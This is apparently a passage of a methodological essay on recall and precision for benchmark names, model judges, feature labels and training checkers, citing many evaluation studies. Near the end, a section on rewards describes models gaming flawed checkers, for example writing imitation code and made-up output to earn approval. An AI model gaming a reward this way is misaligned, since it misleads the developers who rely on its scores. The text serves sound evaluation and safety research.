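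We can apply recall and precision to a test's name by treating the situations in which the trait matters as the real instances and the test's items as the picks. This choice suits anyone who builds a test or relies on its score. If we only wanted to know what a finished test contains, we would treat the name as a description of its items, as with SAEBench's "feature absorption", and recall and precision would swap.

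### Messick's two threats

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes two major threats to construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the trait, and the second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something other than the trait. Messick holds that both affect every assessment.

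A test that underrepresents a concept has low recall. Suppose sycophancy has four forms: undeserved praise, agreement with a user's politics, support for delusions, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. A test that covers only the last has a recall of 1/4 if we count forms. Construct-irrelevant variance often comes from low precision. If 30 of a test's 100 items contain no user opinion or wish for the model to cater to, the test's precision is 70%.

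The second match does not hold because precision is calculated from items, while Messick is concerned with scores. Suppose all 100 items are on topic. In each, a user objects to a model's correct answer to a math problem, and the model either keeps its answer or accepts the objection.

| Model | Gives in to please the user | Gives in because it can't check the math | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 15 |
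| B | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The test rates model B as twice as sycophantic as model A, although B gives in to please the user only half as often. Removing items wouldn't help, because every item concerns sycophancy. It would be better to also ask each model neutrally to check its answer, and measure how often it changes its answer anyway.

Factors unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can raise or lower scores. In Messick's examples, a test of subject knowledge is too hard for poor readers if it demands a lot of reading, and a reading test is too easy for students who already know the passage. Language models have the same advantage as those students when their training data contains the test questions.

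Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the trait being measured. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to "mathematical knowledge" but is part of the broader "mathematical power". If a test's name doesn't make clear what the trait includes, people can reasonably disagree about whether the score is contaminated.

### What benchmark authors report

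A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The search began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and a manual check left the final 445. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

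Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were for contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to tell what a test leaves out.

The choice of items can also lower recall. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available data, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

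Other features make scores depend on irrelevant abilities. For instance, 21.1% of the benchmarks required an output format that can be difficult in itself. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, also tests reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of grade-school math but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning, so whether a test matches its name can depend on how broad the name is.

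Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid. The other benchmarks may still be valid, because the review covers only what authors reported, and a good test can come with a poor justification. The reviewers' judgments were also only moderately consistent. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance.

The review itself has a recall problem because GPT-4o mini could only remove papers. In a check on 50 papers, the model's F1 was 84%, which guarantees only that its recall was at least 72% on that sample. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies publish outside conferences.

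### Whether the items cover the trait

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark items for ones that fit a described use. To find gaps, they compared six variants of each of 20 broad skills, such as writing a function in different programming languages. A judge then rated whether the retrieved items were relevant.

| Variant | Relevant share of retrieved items |
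|---|---|
| a function in Python | 86.7% |
| a function in Java | 28.6% |
| a function in Go | 10.0% |
| a fantasy story | 75.9% |
| a historical fiction story | 51.7% |

A "coding" score based on these items would mostly reflect Python. The evidence is indirect, because a low share could also mean the search missed relevant items. In a separate test on academic subjects, the tool's recall was only 0.42, which Diddee and colleagues attribute to overlap between subjects. But a plain keyword search showed the same trends, so the gap for Go is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

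Benchmarks may have no questions about some traits. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% reliability. No question concerned self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. The finding applies to public benchmark questions, and a long interaction would probably test these capabilities better than a single question.

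Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, looked for both threats. GPT-4o rated how much each of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A benchmark lacked "sensitivity" if it didn't cover a wide range of difficulty in the ability it claimed to measure, and "specificity" if it covered a wide range in other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time lacked sensitivity. A civil service exam, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, lacked specificity because it also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

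This kind of sensitivity differs from recall. A test that included every type of question about time, but only at one level of difficulty, would still have low sensitivity in this sense.

### Whether the scores follow the trait

Scores can reveal contamination that reading the items doesn't. Two tests of the same trait should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on 48 of them.

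Many safety tests that supposedly measure the same trait ranked models quite differently. Correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative for tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Tests of reasoning and knowledge had the opposite problem, since reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as tests within each group correlated with one another.

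A weak correlation between two bias tests doesn't show which threat is responsible. Each test might accurately measure a different part of bias, or one might mostly measure something else. Desai and colleagues also caution that many safety traits may have several dimensions.

Their clearest case of contamination is the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As in the math example, the items are on topic but the score partly reflects another ability. This matters because companies often publish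 BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

The analysis doesn't account for general ability, which could affect scores on both BBQ and the reasoning tests. I therefore think it is convincing evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on how capable a model is, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the specific cause.

A test's scoring format can also affect how it ranks models. In a statistical comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared trait did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tests with similar labels depend on different mixtures of abilities.

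### Building a test from a worded behavior

With newer evaluation tools, the wording of a behavior's description determines most of the test. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes such a description and has a model write scenarios that might bring out the behavior. Another model then plays the user and any software tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

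One evaluation measures "delusional sycophancy", defined as validating a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. The word "delusional" makes the name accurate, because the test leaves out most of what "sycophancy" alone would cover.

Even a careful description can produce different tests, depending on which model carries it out. When several models wrote political scenarios from the same instructions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant. Another experiment tested a model instructed to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. It scored only about one point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points higher when other models ran them. Readers can't tell from the behavior's description alone which of these tests produced a score.

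*Bloom* distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary ones for nine out of ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the model with the quirk. The result is reassuring for strong behaviors, but the planted quirks came from explicit instructions and may be easier to detect than subtle natural ones.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes test cases from records of real work by AI agents. A user describes an undesirable behavior, a program searches the records for signs of it, and a model checks the candidates. Each confirmed case becomes a test in which another model continues from just before the agent misbehaved. The system built 107 benchmarks with 4,125 cases from 252,557 sessions.

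Two annotators both confirmed the requested behavior in 84 of 100 sampled cases, so precision is fairly high. They rated 78% of the system's interpretations of the descriptions fully accurate and another 17% partly correct, because these missed a condition or changed the scope.

Recall is unknown, because the model checks only what the program retrieves. The system treats a shortage of candidates as a sign that the search may be too narrow, but a search can find plenty of candidates and still miss a whole variety of the behavior. Min and colleagues also exclude behaviors that leave no searchable signs. The nine models they tested passed only 26.7% of cases on average. Every case starts at a point where an agent had already gone wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary work.

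### How often judges misidentify the behavior

A judge's false negative rate is the share of real instances it misses, or 1 minus recall. Its false positive rate is the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Three studies publish enough detail to calculate both rates against human labels. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests a judge of deception, *PersistBench* (2026) tests one of sycophancy in models with long-term memory, and *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests one of code that relies on invented packages or functions. The last column shows what each judge's precision would be if its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of cases were real instances.

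| Study | Real instances in the labeled set | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision in the labeled set | Precision at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidently Deceptive* | about 68% | 11% | 11% | 94% | 7% |
| *PersistBench* | 62% | 19% | 26% | 83% | 3% |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | 33% | 7% | 5% | 89% | 15% |

As with balanced tests of feature labels, precision looks high mainly because the behavior is common in the labeled set. *PersistBench*'s false positive rate is based on only 19 acceptable responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 51%. *Refusing the Impossible* re-examined its own labels only where the judge disagreed, which can make the judge look better but not worse.

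Many studies report a single measure of agreement, which can hide both kinds of error. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their best judge's scores and human scores on 40 transcripts. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have a perfect rank correlation, as long as no score hit the top of the scale, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to 7 or above, which meets the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing low, medium and high scores, and found the best agreement on low and high scores.

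A judge can also reach the right score for the wrong reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84. But when the judge and the human raters marked which faults from a list they had seen, the F1 between their marks was only 0.11.

Human labels are sometimes debatable. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts label 4,496 answers for whether they respect human rights. In one case, three models' answers supported heavier police patrols in some neighborhoods because of crime statistics, and the experts labeled all three misaligned. Other experts might disagree with those labels, so it would be unclear whether a judge that accepts the answers has made a mistake.

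Agreement between model judges is a poor substitute for human labels because judges can make the same mistakes. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges disagreed on 530 responses by AI tutors. The researchers reviewed all 530 and found sycophancy in 520. They also reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges had agreed, and found sycophancy in 10 that both had passed.

When a behavior is rare, an estimate of a judge's recall has to account for how the transcripts were sampled. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 40 of the flagged transcripts and confirm 32, then read 40 of the unflagged ones and find two real instances. Applying these rates to all 50 flagged and 950 unflagged transcripts, the judge found about 40 real instances and missed about 48. Its recall is therefore about 46%, not the 94% (32/34) that the raw counts would give.

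*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) weights its results this way, but has only ten labeled cases per judge. It presents the check as a way to detect serious faults rather than to estimate error rates. That is sensible, since in the example, finding one missed instance instead of two would have raised estimated recall from 46% to 63%.

### What judge errors do to a reported rate

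Suppose that a behavior's true rate is *γ*, the judge's recall is *R*, and its false positive rate is *F*. The evaluation then reports

*p* = *Rγ* + *F*(1 − *γ*)

The first part comes from real instances and the second from false alarms. The results below are for a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 2%.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 0% |
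| 0.5% | 2.39% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.78% | 29% |
| 10% | 9.80% | 82% |
| 50% | 41.00% | 98% |

At a true rate of 1%, the reported rate is 2.78%, and only 29% of flags are correct. If a developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to 2.39%. In 1,000 transcripts, that is a drop from about 28 flags to 24, well within random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 26,000 transcripts from each version of the model, compared with about 4,700 if the judge were perfect.

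For rare behaviors, false positives distort the reported rate far more than misses do. At a true rate of 1%, raising recall to 100% would make the reported rate slightly less accurate, at 2.98%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% would bring the reported rate to 1.00%, because the remaining false positives would happen to balance the misses. Without either change, misses outnumber false positives above a true rate of about 9%, and the reported rate is too low.

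### Correcting the rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

*γ* = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

A reported rate of 2.78% then gives (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with error rates estimated from human-labeled cases and a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those rates.

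That uncertainty can be large. If the judge flags two of 100 transcripts without the behavior, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Even if we know recall exactly, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.2%. If the estimated false positive rate is higher than the reported rate, the formula gives a negative number, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. The correction also becomes unstable when *R* is close to *F*, because it divides by a number near zero.

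A reported rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in an agent that handles transactions, and that flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a rate of 0% can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels. That is slightly too strong if the judge's recall is known for the same kind of cases. With a recall of 0.2, zero flags in 1,000 cases would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But if the judge has zero recall for some kind of failure, the absence of flags is no evidence that this kind is rare, however many cases the judge checks.

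The most serious weakness appears when researchers use one set of error rates for several models. For example, they might measure a judge's error rates on an old model and apply them to three new ones, each with a true rate of 1%.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Reported rate | Corrected with the old model's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.8 | 2% | 2.78% | 1.0% |
| New model, same errors | 0.8 | 2% | 2.78% | 1.0% |
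| New model, subtler instances | 0.4 | 2% | 2.38% | 0.5% |
| New model, more false alarms | 0.8 | 3% | 3.77% | 2.3% |

If instances become subtler, that can look like an improvement, as it can in audits that re-check only the flagged transcripts. The correction can't prevent this, because it relies on error rates that no longer apply.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates this way assumes the judge behaves the same on every model. Researchers rarely check that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measures how well a judge recognizes similar comments in sets that include AI reviews, then also applies the correction to pairs of human reviews. It calls the assumption plausible but untested.

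The alternative is to label a random sample of each model's transcripts and use the judge only to refine the result:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all transcripts − judge's rate in the sample)

The parameter *λ* sets the judge's weight in the estimate. Suppose people find the behavior in 1.2% of the sample, while the judge flags 3.0% of the sample and 2.8% of all transcripts. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 1.2% + (2.8% − 3.0%) = 1.0%. The method allows the judge to make different errors on different models, because each model's estimate uses human labels of that model's transcripts.

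This takes a lot of labeling when the behavior is rare. With human labels alone, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would again take about 4,700 transcripts per model. Adding a judge with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 2% would reduce that number by about a fifth at best.

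## Choosing the criterion by how the description will be used

People can use a description to infer that a case is an instance because it fits, or that it isn't one because it doesn't fit. Precision is the probability that the first inference is right. The second is wrong whenever the description misses an instance, so its reliability depends on recall.

One inference can be safe while the other is not. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines programs and models that check answers to math, logic and coding problems. When a language model checked its own solutions to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong. But it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so a pass was much weaker evidence than a rejection.

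### The argument from use

The case for choosing a criterion by use has three premises:

1. A description supports both inferences, and they can differ in reliability.
2. Each use of a description relies on one of the inferences or on both.
3. An error matters according to its cost, its frequency and the chance that a later step corrects it.

These factors can change when the same description is used for a new purpose, so the use should determine the criterion, whether the description is a feature label, a rule, a rubric or the name of a test.

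The first premise needs a qualification for rare concepts. If one text in 1,000 is an instance and a label misses half of them, only about one in 2,000 rejected texts is an instance, so the second inference is almost always right about a single text. Low recall is a problem when someone applies the inference to a whole collection and concludes that it contains no more instances.

*ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on software that finds requirements in documents, illustrates the second premise. Recall matters more when the aim is to discover as many requirements as possible. *ReqSeek* emphasizes precision because it puts the software's selections into a dataset, where every false positive becomes an error.

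For the third premise, it matters which errors a later step can correct. Re-checking flagged transcripts, for example, removes false alarms but can't recover misses. *When Plans Change Answers* (2026) concludes that when filters run one after another, an early one can have low precision if a strict one follows. This works best if the two filters make independent mistakes, since the later one can't correct cases that it also misreads.

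### What each error costs

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a formula for the expected cost of a classifier's errors. With a factor added for later correction, it is

cost per case = *γ*(1 − *R*) × *u*_miss × *c*_miss + (1 − *γ*)*F* × *u*_false × *c*_false

Here *γ* is the base rate, *R* is recall, and *F* is the share of non-instances that the description wrongly picks. The losses from a miss and a false pick are *c*_miss and *c*_false, and *u*_miss and *u*_false are the chances that no later step corrects each error. If people check the picks, their time is an additional loss.

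We can apply this to the two labels that tied with an F1 of 0.64. The concept had 90 real instances among 100,000 texts. The narrow label missed 45 of them and wrongly picked 5 texts, while the broad one missed 9 and wrongly picked 81. Switching to the broad label avoids 36 misses but adds 76 false picks, so the broad label is better if a miss does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false pick. The harm values below are invented and already allow for later correction and checking time.

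| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false pick | Total for the narrow label | Total for the broad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read every pick | 50 | 1 | 2,255 | 531 |
| A program suspends the author of every pick | 1 | 20 | 145 | 1,629 |

### Searching, ruling out and acting

When people search for candidates they will check, misses are usually more serious than false positives. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026) compares two hypothetical tools for a task in which 10% of cases are real instances. The table shows how each tool would perform on 1,000 cases.

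| Tool | Recall | Precision | F1 | Picks to check | Instances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 0.79 | 129 | 90 |

F1 ranks tool B higher, but tool A finds ten more instances for 71 more checks, or about seven checks per instance. Finding the same ten after using tool B would mean reading all 871 cases it rejected, or about 87 per instance.

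The share of cases that people have to check is *γR*/*P*, where *γ* is the base rate, *R* is recall and *P* is precision, so rarer concepts allow lower precision. At a base rate of 1%, a tool with perfect recall and only 5% precision still leaves people just a fifth of the cases to read. Berry limits this argument to tasks that people can't skip and would otherwise do by hand, but considers precision critical for a web search engine because irrelevant results drive customers away.

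Claiming that a behavior is absent applies the second inference to every case at once. Suppose a set of transcripts contains five instances, and a description picks out each one independently with probability *R*. The chance of missing all five is (1 − *R*)⁵, which is 3% at a recall of 0.5 and 33% at a recall of 0.2. In practice, misses often share a cause, such as a form of the behavior that the description omits, which makes missing all five more likely. False positives do less harm here because someone can check them before abandoning the claim.

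Acting on one flagged case relies only on the first inference. Provost and Fawcett's decision rule implies that acting is worthwhile if

precision > *c*_false / (*c*_false + *c*_miss)

If wrongly suspending a user is four times as bad as leaving an offender alone, precision has to exceed 80%. Only the narrow label meets that threshold, with 90% precision compared to 50% for the broad one. The narrow label's 45 misses don't make a user it flags any less likely to be an offender. But if a person reads each flagged message before any suspension, the label is only used to find messages for review, and the broad one becomes the better choice.

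### Why rewards make false positives worse

In these three uses, the description doesn't affect which cases occur, but using it as a reward does, because training makes a model produce more of whatever the checker accepts.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, and gets each one right in half of its attempts. In 1% of attempts at every problem, it happens to use a trick that gets a wrong answer approved. At first, 30 of every 31 approvals are for correct answers, so the checker's precision is 97%. If training continues until every attempt earns approval, the model will mostly solve the 60 problems. On the other 40 it will always use the trick, because nothing else earns a reward there. Precision falls below 60%, although the checker hasn't changed.

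Wrong rejections tend to correct themselves. If a checker rejects correct answers in one format, the model can still earn the reward by switching to another format.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error in controlled training runs. The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced one error at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, training took longer but reached a similar level. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the true sum, training stalled, and by about step 50 the checker was approving nearly every wrong answer.

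In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its mostly correct solutions with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. The final share of correct answers was 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). Training could collapse even when the checker wrongly approved very few answers at the start, so its initial error rate was a poor predictor of these outcomes.

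Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. For instance, a model didn't learn to use a word that earned approval only half the time. In one study, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% without errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose ordinary tests let some wrong code pass. The share of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat, and the models still improved.

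False positives therefore deserve extra weight mainly when a model can learn to produce them, as models trained on rubric coverage did with padding. It is hard to know in advance whether a model can learn this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally cannot detect wrongly approved answers from what they observe during training, so someone has to check a sample of approved answers independently. In the paper's experiments, correcting the reward with these checks reduced the wrongly approved answers and increased the correct ones.

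Recall also matters, because a model learns nothing from correct answers that earn no reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### The exchange rate inside F1

One objection is that a balanced score such as F1 should always decide, because it penalizes both errors. F1 and correlation do rule out useless labels, but a balanced score still sets an exchange rate between misses and false picks. With *n* real instances,

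F1 = 2TP / (*n* + TP + FP)

F1 stays the same if each additional instance found comes with (2 − F1)/F1 additional false picks. At an F1 of 0.64, that is 2.1 false picks, which is the break-even point between the narrow and broad labels. At an F1 of 0.2, it is nine. This number depends on how good the label already is, not on how much harm the errors do. Berry's tool A adds about six false picks for each additional instance it finds compared with tool B. At this level, more than two would lower F1, so tool A scores lower.

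Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found that it was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three conferences they reviewed. They argue that equal weighting makes little sense in prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects.

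F-beta can weight recall against precision more appropriately. Berry suggests setting *β* to at least 1/*γ*, because finding one instance by hand takes about 1/*γ* checks. With *β* = 10, tool A scores 0.99 and tool B 0.90. But this choice of *β* is based on the task, so it supports choosing the criterion by how the description will be used.

### Labels with unknown future uses

People who publish feature labels often can't know how others will use them. Provost and Fawcett faced the same problem with classifiers when they didn't know what the base rate would be or how serious each kind of error would be. Their method plots each classifier by *R* and *F* and keeps only those that would be best under some combination of base rate and error seriousness.

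Suppose a third label finds 54 of the 90 instances and wrongly picks 50 other texts. The narrow label is better than this one whenever a miss does less harm than five false picks, and the broad label is better whenever a miss does more harm than about 1.1 false picks. At least one of the two is always better than the third label, so nobody needs it. A publisher could offer the narrow and broad labels together, each with its recall and false positive rate, and let users choose.

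Knowing roughly how much worse one kind of error is than the other is often enough to choose. If a miss is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false pick, the broad label is better across the whole range. When the best choice changes within the range, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the expected loss over plausible values only.

### Causal effect

Another objection is that recall and precision both matter less than a feature's effect on the model's output. Even an accurate label may describe a feature that the model doesn't use. This objection is decisive for someone who wants to change a model's behavior by amplifying a feature. It matters much less for monitoring, because a feature that is reliably active on requests for malware is useful for detecting them even if it has no influence on the model's answer.

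Recall and precision still matter when a description is used for interventions and judged by causal effect, because a description of an effect can also be too narrow or too broad. Suppose amplifying a feature makes answers more formal and much shorter. The label "makes answers formal" is accurate, but it omits the change in length, so a developer who relies on it will be surprised by the short answers.

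### Estimating recall from rejected cases

Recall seems impossible to measure if nobody knows all the real instances. This is rarely a problem for feature labels, since researchers can run the feature on any text, but it is a serious problem for behaviors in large sets of transcripts. Lawyers have long had the same difficulty when they search a company's documents for evidence. Blair and Maron (1985) studied such a search for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. Blair (1986) reports in *Full Text Retrieval* that the searchers believed they had over 75% of the relevant documents, but sampling showed that they had less than 20%.

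Reading the selected cases can't show whether any instances were missed, because those cases look the same whether none or all of the rejected cases are instances. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this.

Reading a random sample of the rejected cases helps estimate how many instances the description missed. If a share *q* of the rejected cases are instances, a sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, the highest share that is still plausible when the sample contains no instances. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, *q* could still be 0.1%, so a million rejected cases could contain about 1,000 misses. If the description found 500 instances, its recall could be as low as 500/1,500, or one third.

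Showing that recall is at least 90% would require reading a sample of more than 50,000 rejected cases and finding no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other way of choosing which cases to read can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are.

Estimating recall takes far less reading for common concepts than for rare ones. In one example, a search picks 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 picked sentences and none in a sample of 300 rejected ones. Recall is then at least 85%, at the 95% confidence level. If one of the 300 rejected sentences were relevant, this bound would fall to 79%.

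A lawsuit between O2COOL and Deal Genius shows how uncertain the number of missed documents can remain even after sampling. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the search rejected 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 of these contained two relevant ones. That suggests the search missed about 490 relevant documents, but anything from about 60 to 1,800 is plausible. The law firm Sidley reports that a further search of the rejected documents found 28 more documents, all relevant.

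*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that vendors exaggerate how accurately such samples measure recall. A sample of about 2,400 documents has a nominal margin of error of two percentage points, but that margin applies to the share of rejected documents that are relevant. Two percent of 590,706 documents is almost 12,000, which could be many times more than the search found.

The people who read the sample also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80% of the instances they see, the upper limit on misses rises from 1,000 to 1,250, and recall could be as low as 29%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that people have already reviewed as well as the unreviewed ones. The protocol for the Broiler Chicken lawsuit, described in ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, does this by mixing 500 documents that reviewers accepted, 500 that they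 rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert judges them all without knowing which group each came from.

Researchers who rewrite a description after seeing what it missed need a new sample to test the new wording fairly.

### A study with complete records

In some domains, a complete list of facts makes sampling unnecessary. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 timing data to test how well language models explain race decisions. For a tire strategy, the facts include the number of pit stops, the lap of each stop, the tire changes and the driver's final position. If we treat an explanation as the description and these facts as the real instances, precision is the share of the explanation's claims that the data support, and recall is the share of the facts that the explanation states.

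Six models explained decisions from a test sample of 207 cases in three languages. The table shows two of them.

| Language | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 8.9 |
| English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 73.0% | 80.5% | 8.2 |
| Spanish | Grok 4.3 | 90.1% | 71.0% | 79.4% | 6.8 |
| Spanish | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.1% | 83.2% | 81.7% | 10.6 |
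| Portuguese | Grok 4.3 | 88.7% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 4.3 |
| Portuguese | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 11.7 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of all six models but the lowest F1, because it left out more than half of the facts. Ranking by precision alone favors explanations that say less, since one with a single correct claim would score 100%. The full reversal occurred only in Portuguese. In English and Spanish, the most precise model ranked second by F1.

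Santillana found a similar but milder effect with weather forecasts, where each record contains only a few facts. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (86.4%) but the highest recall (85.0%, compared with about 50% for the other four).

When the prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall on the English racing cases fell from 60% to 47%. Grok 4.3 fell from 84% to 27%, which is odd enough to suggest a measurement problem. Santillana mentions that failed scoring requests at one point counted as zero coverage, before a second round of scoring. High precision doesn't require leaving facts out. After training on template texts that state the key facts, a one-billion-parameter model reached 99.4% precision and 96.8% recall, though it may have learned little more than the template.

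The records are complete only for the types of fact on Santillana's list, and the scoring ignores all other claims. One model's explanation of how a driver held off a rival for two laps included a teammate's name and a claim that the move caused a swing in the title fight. Neither was in the data the model received, but the explanation still scored 100% on precision.
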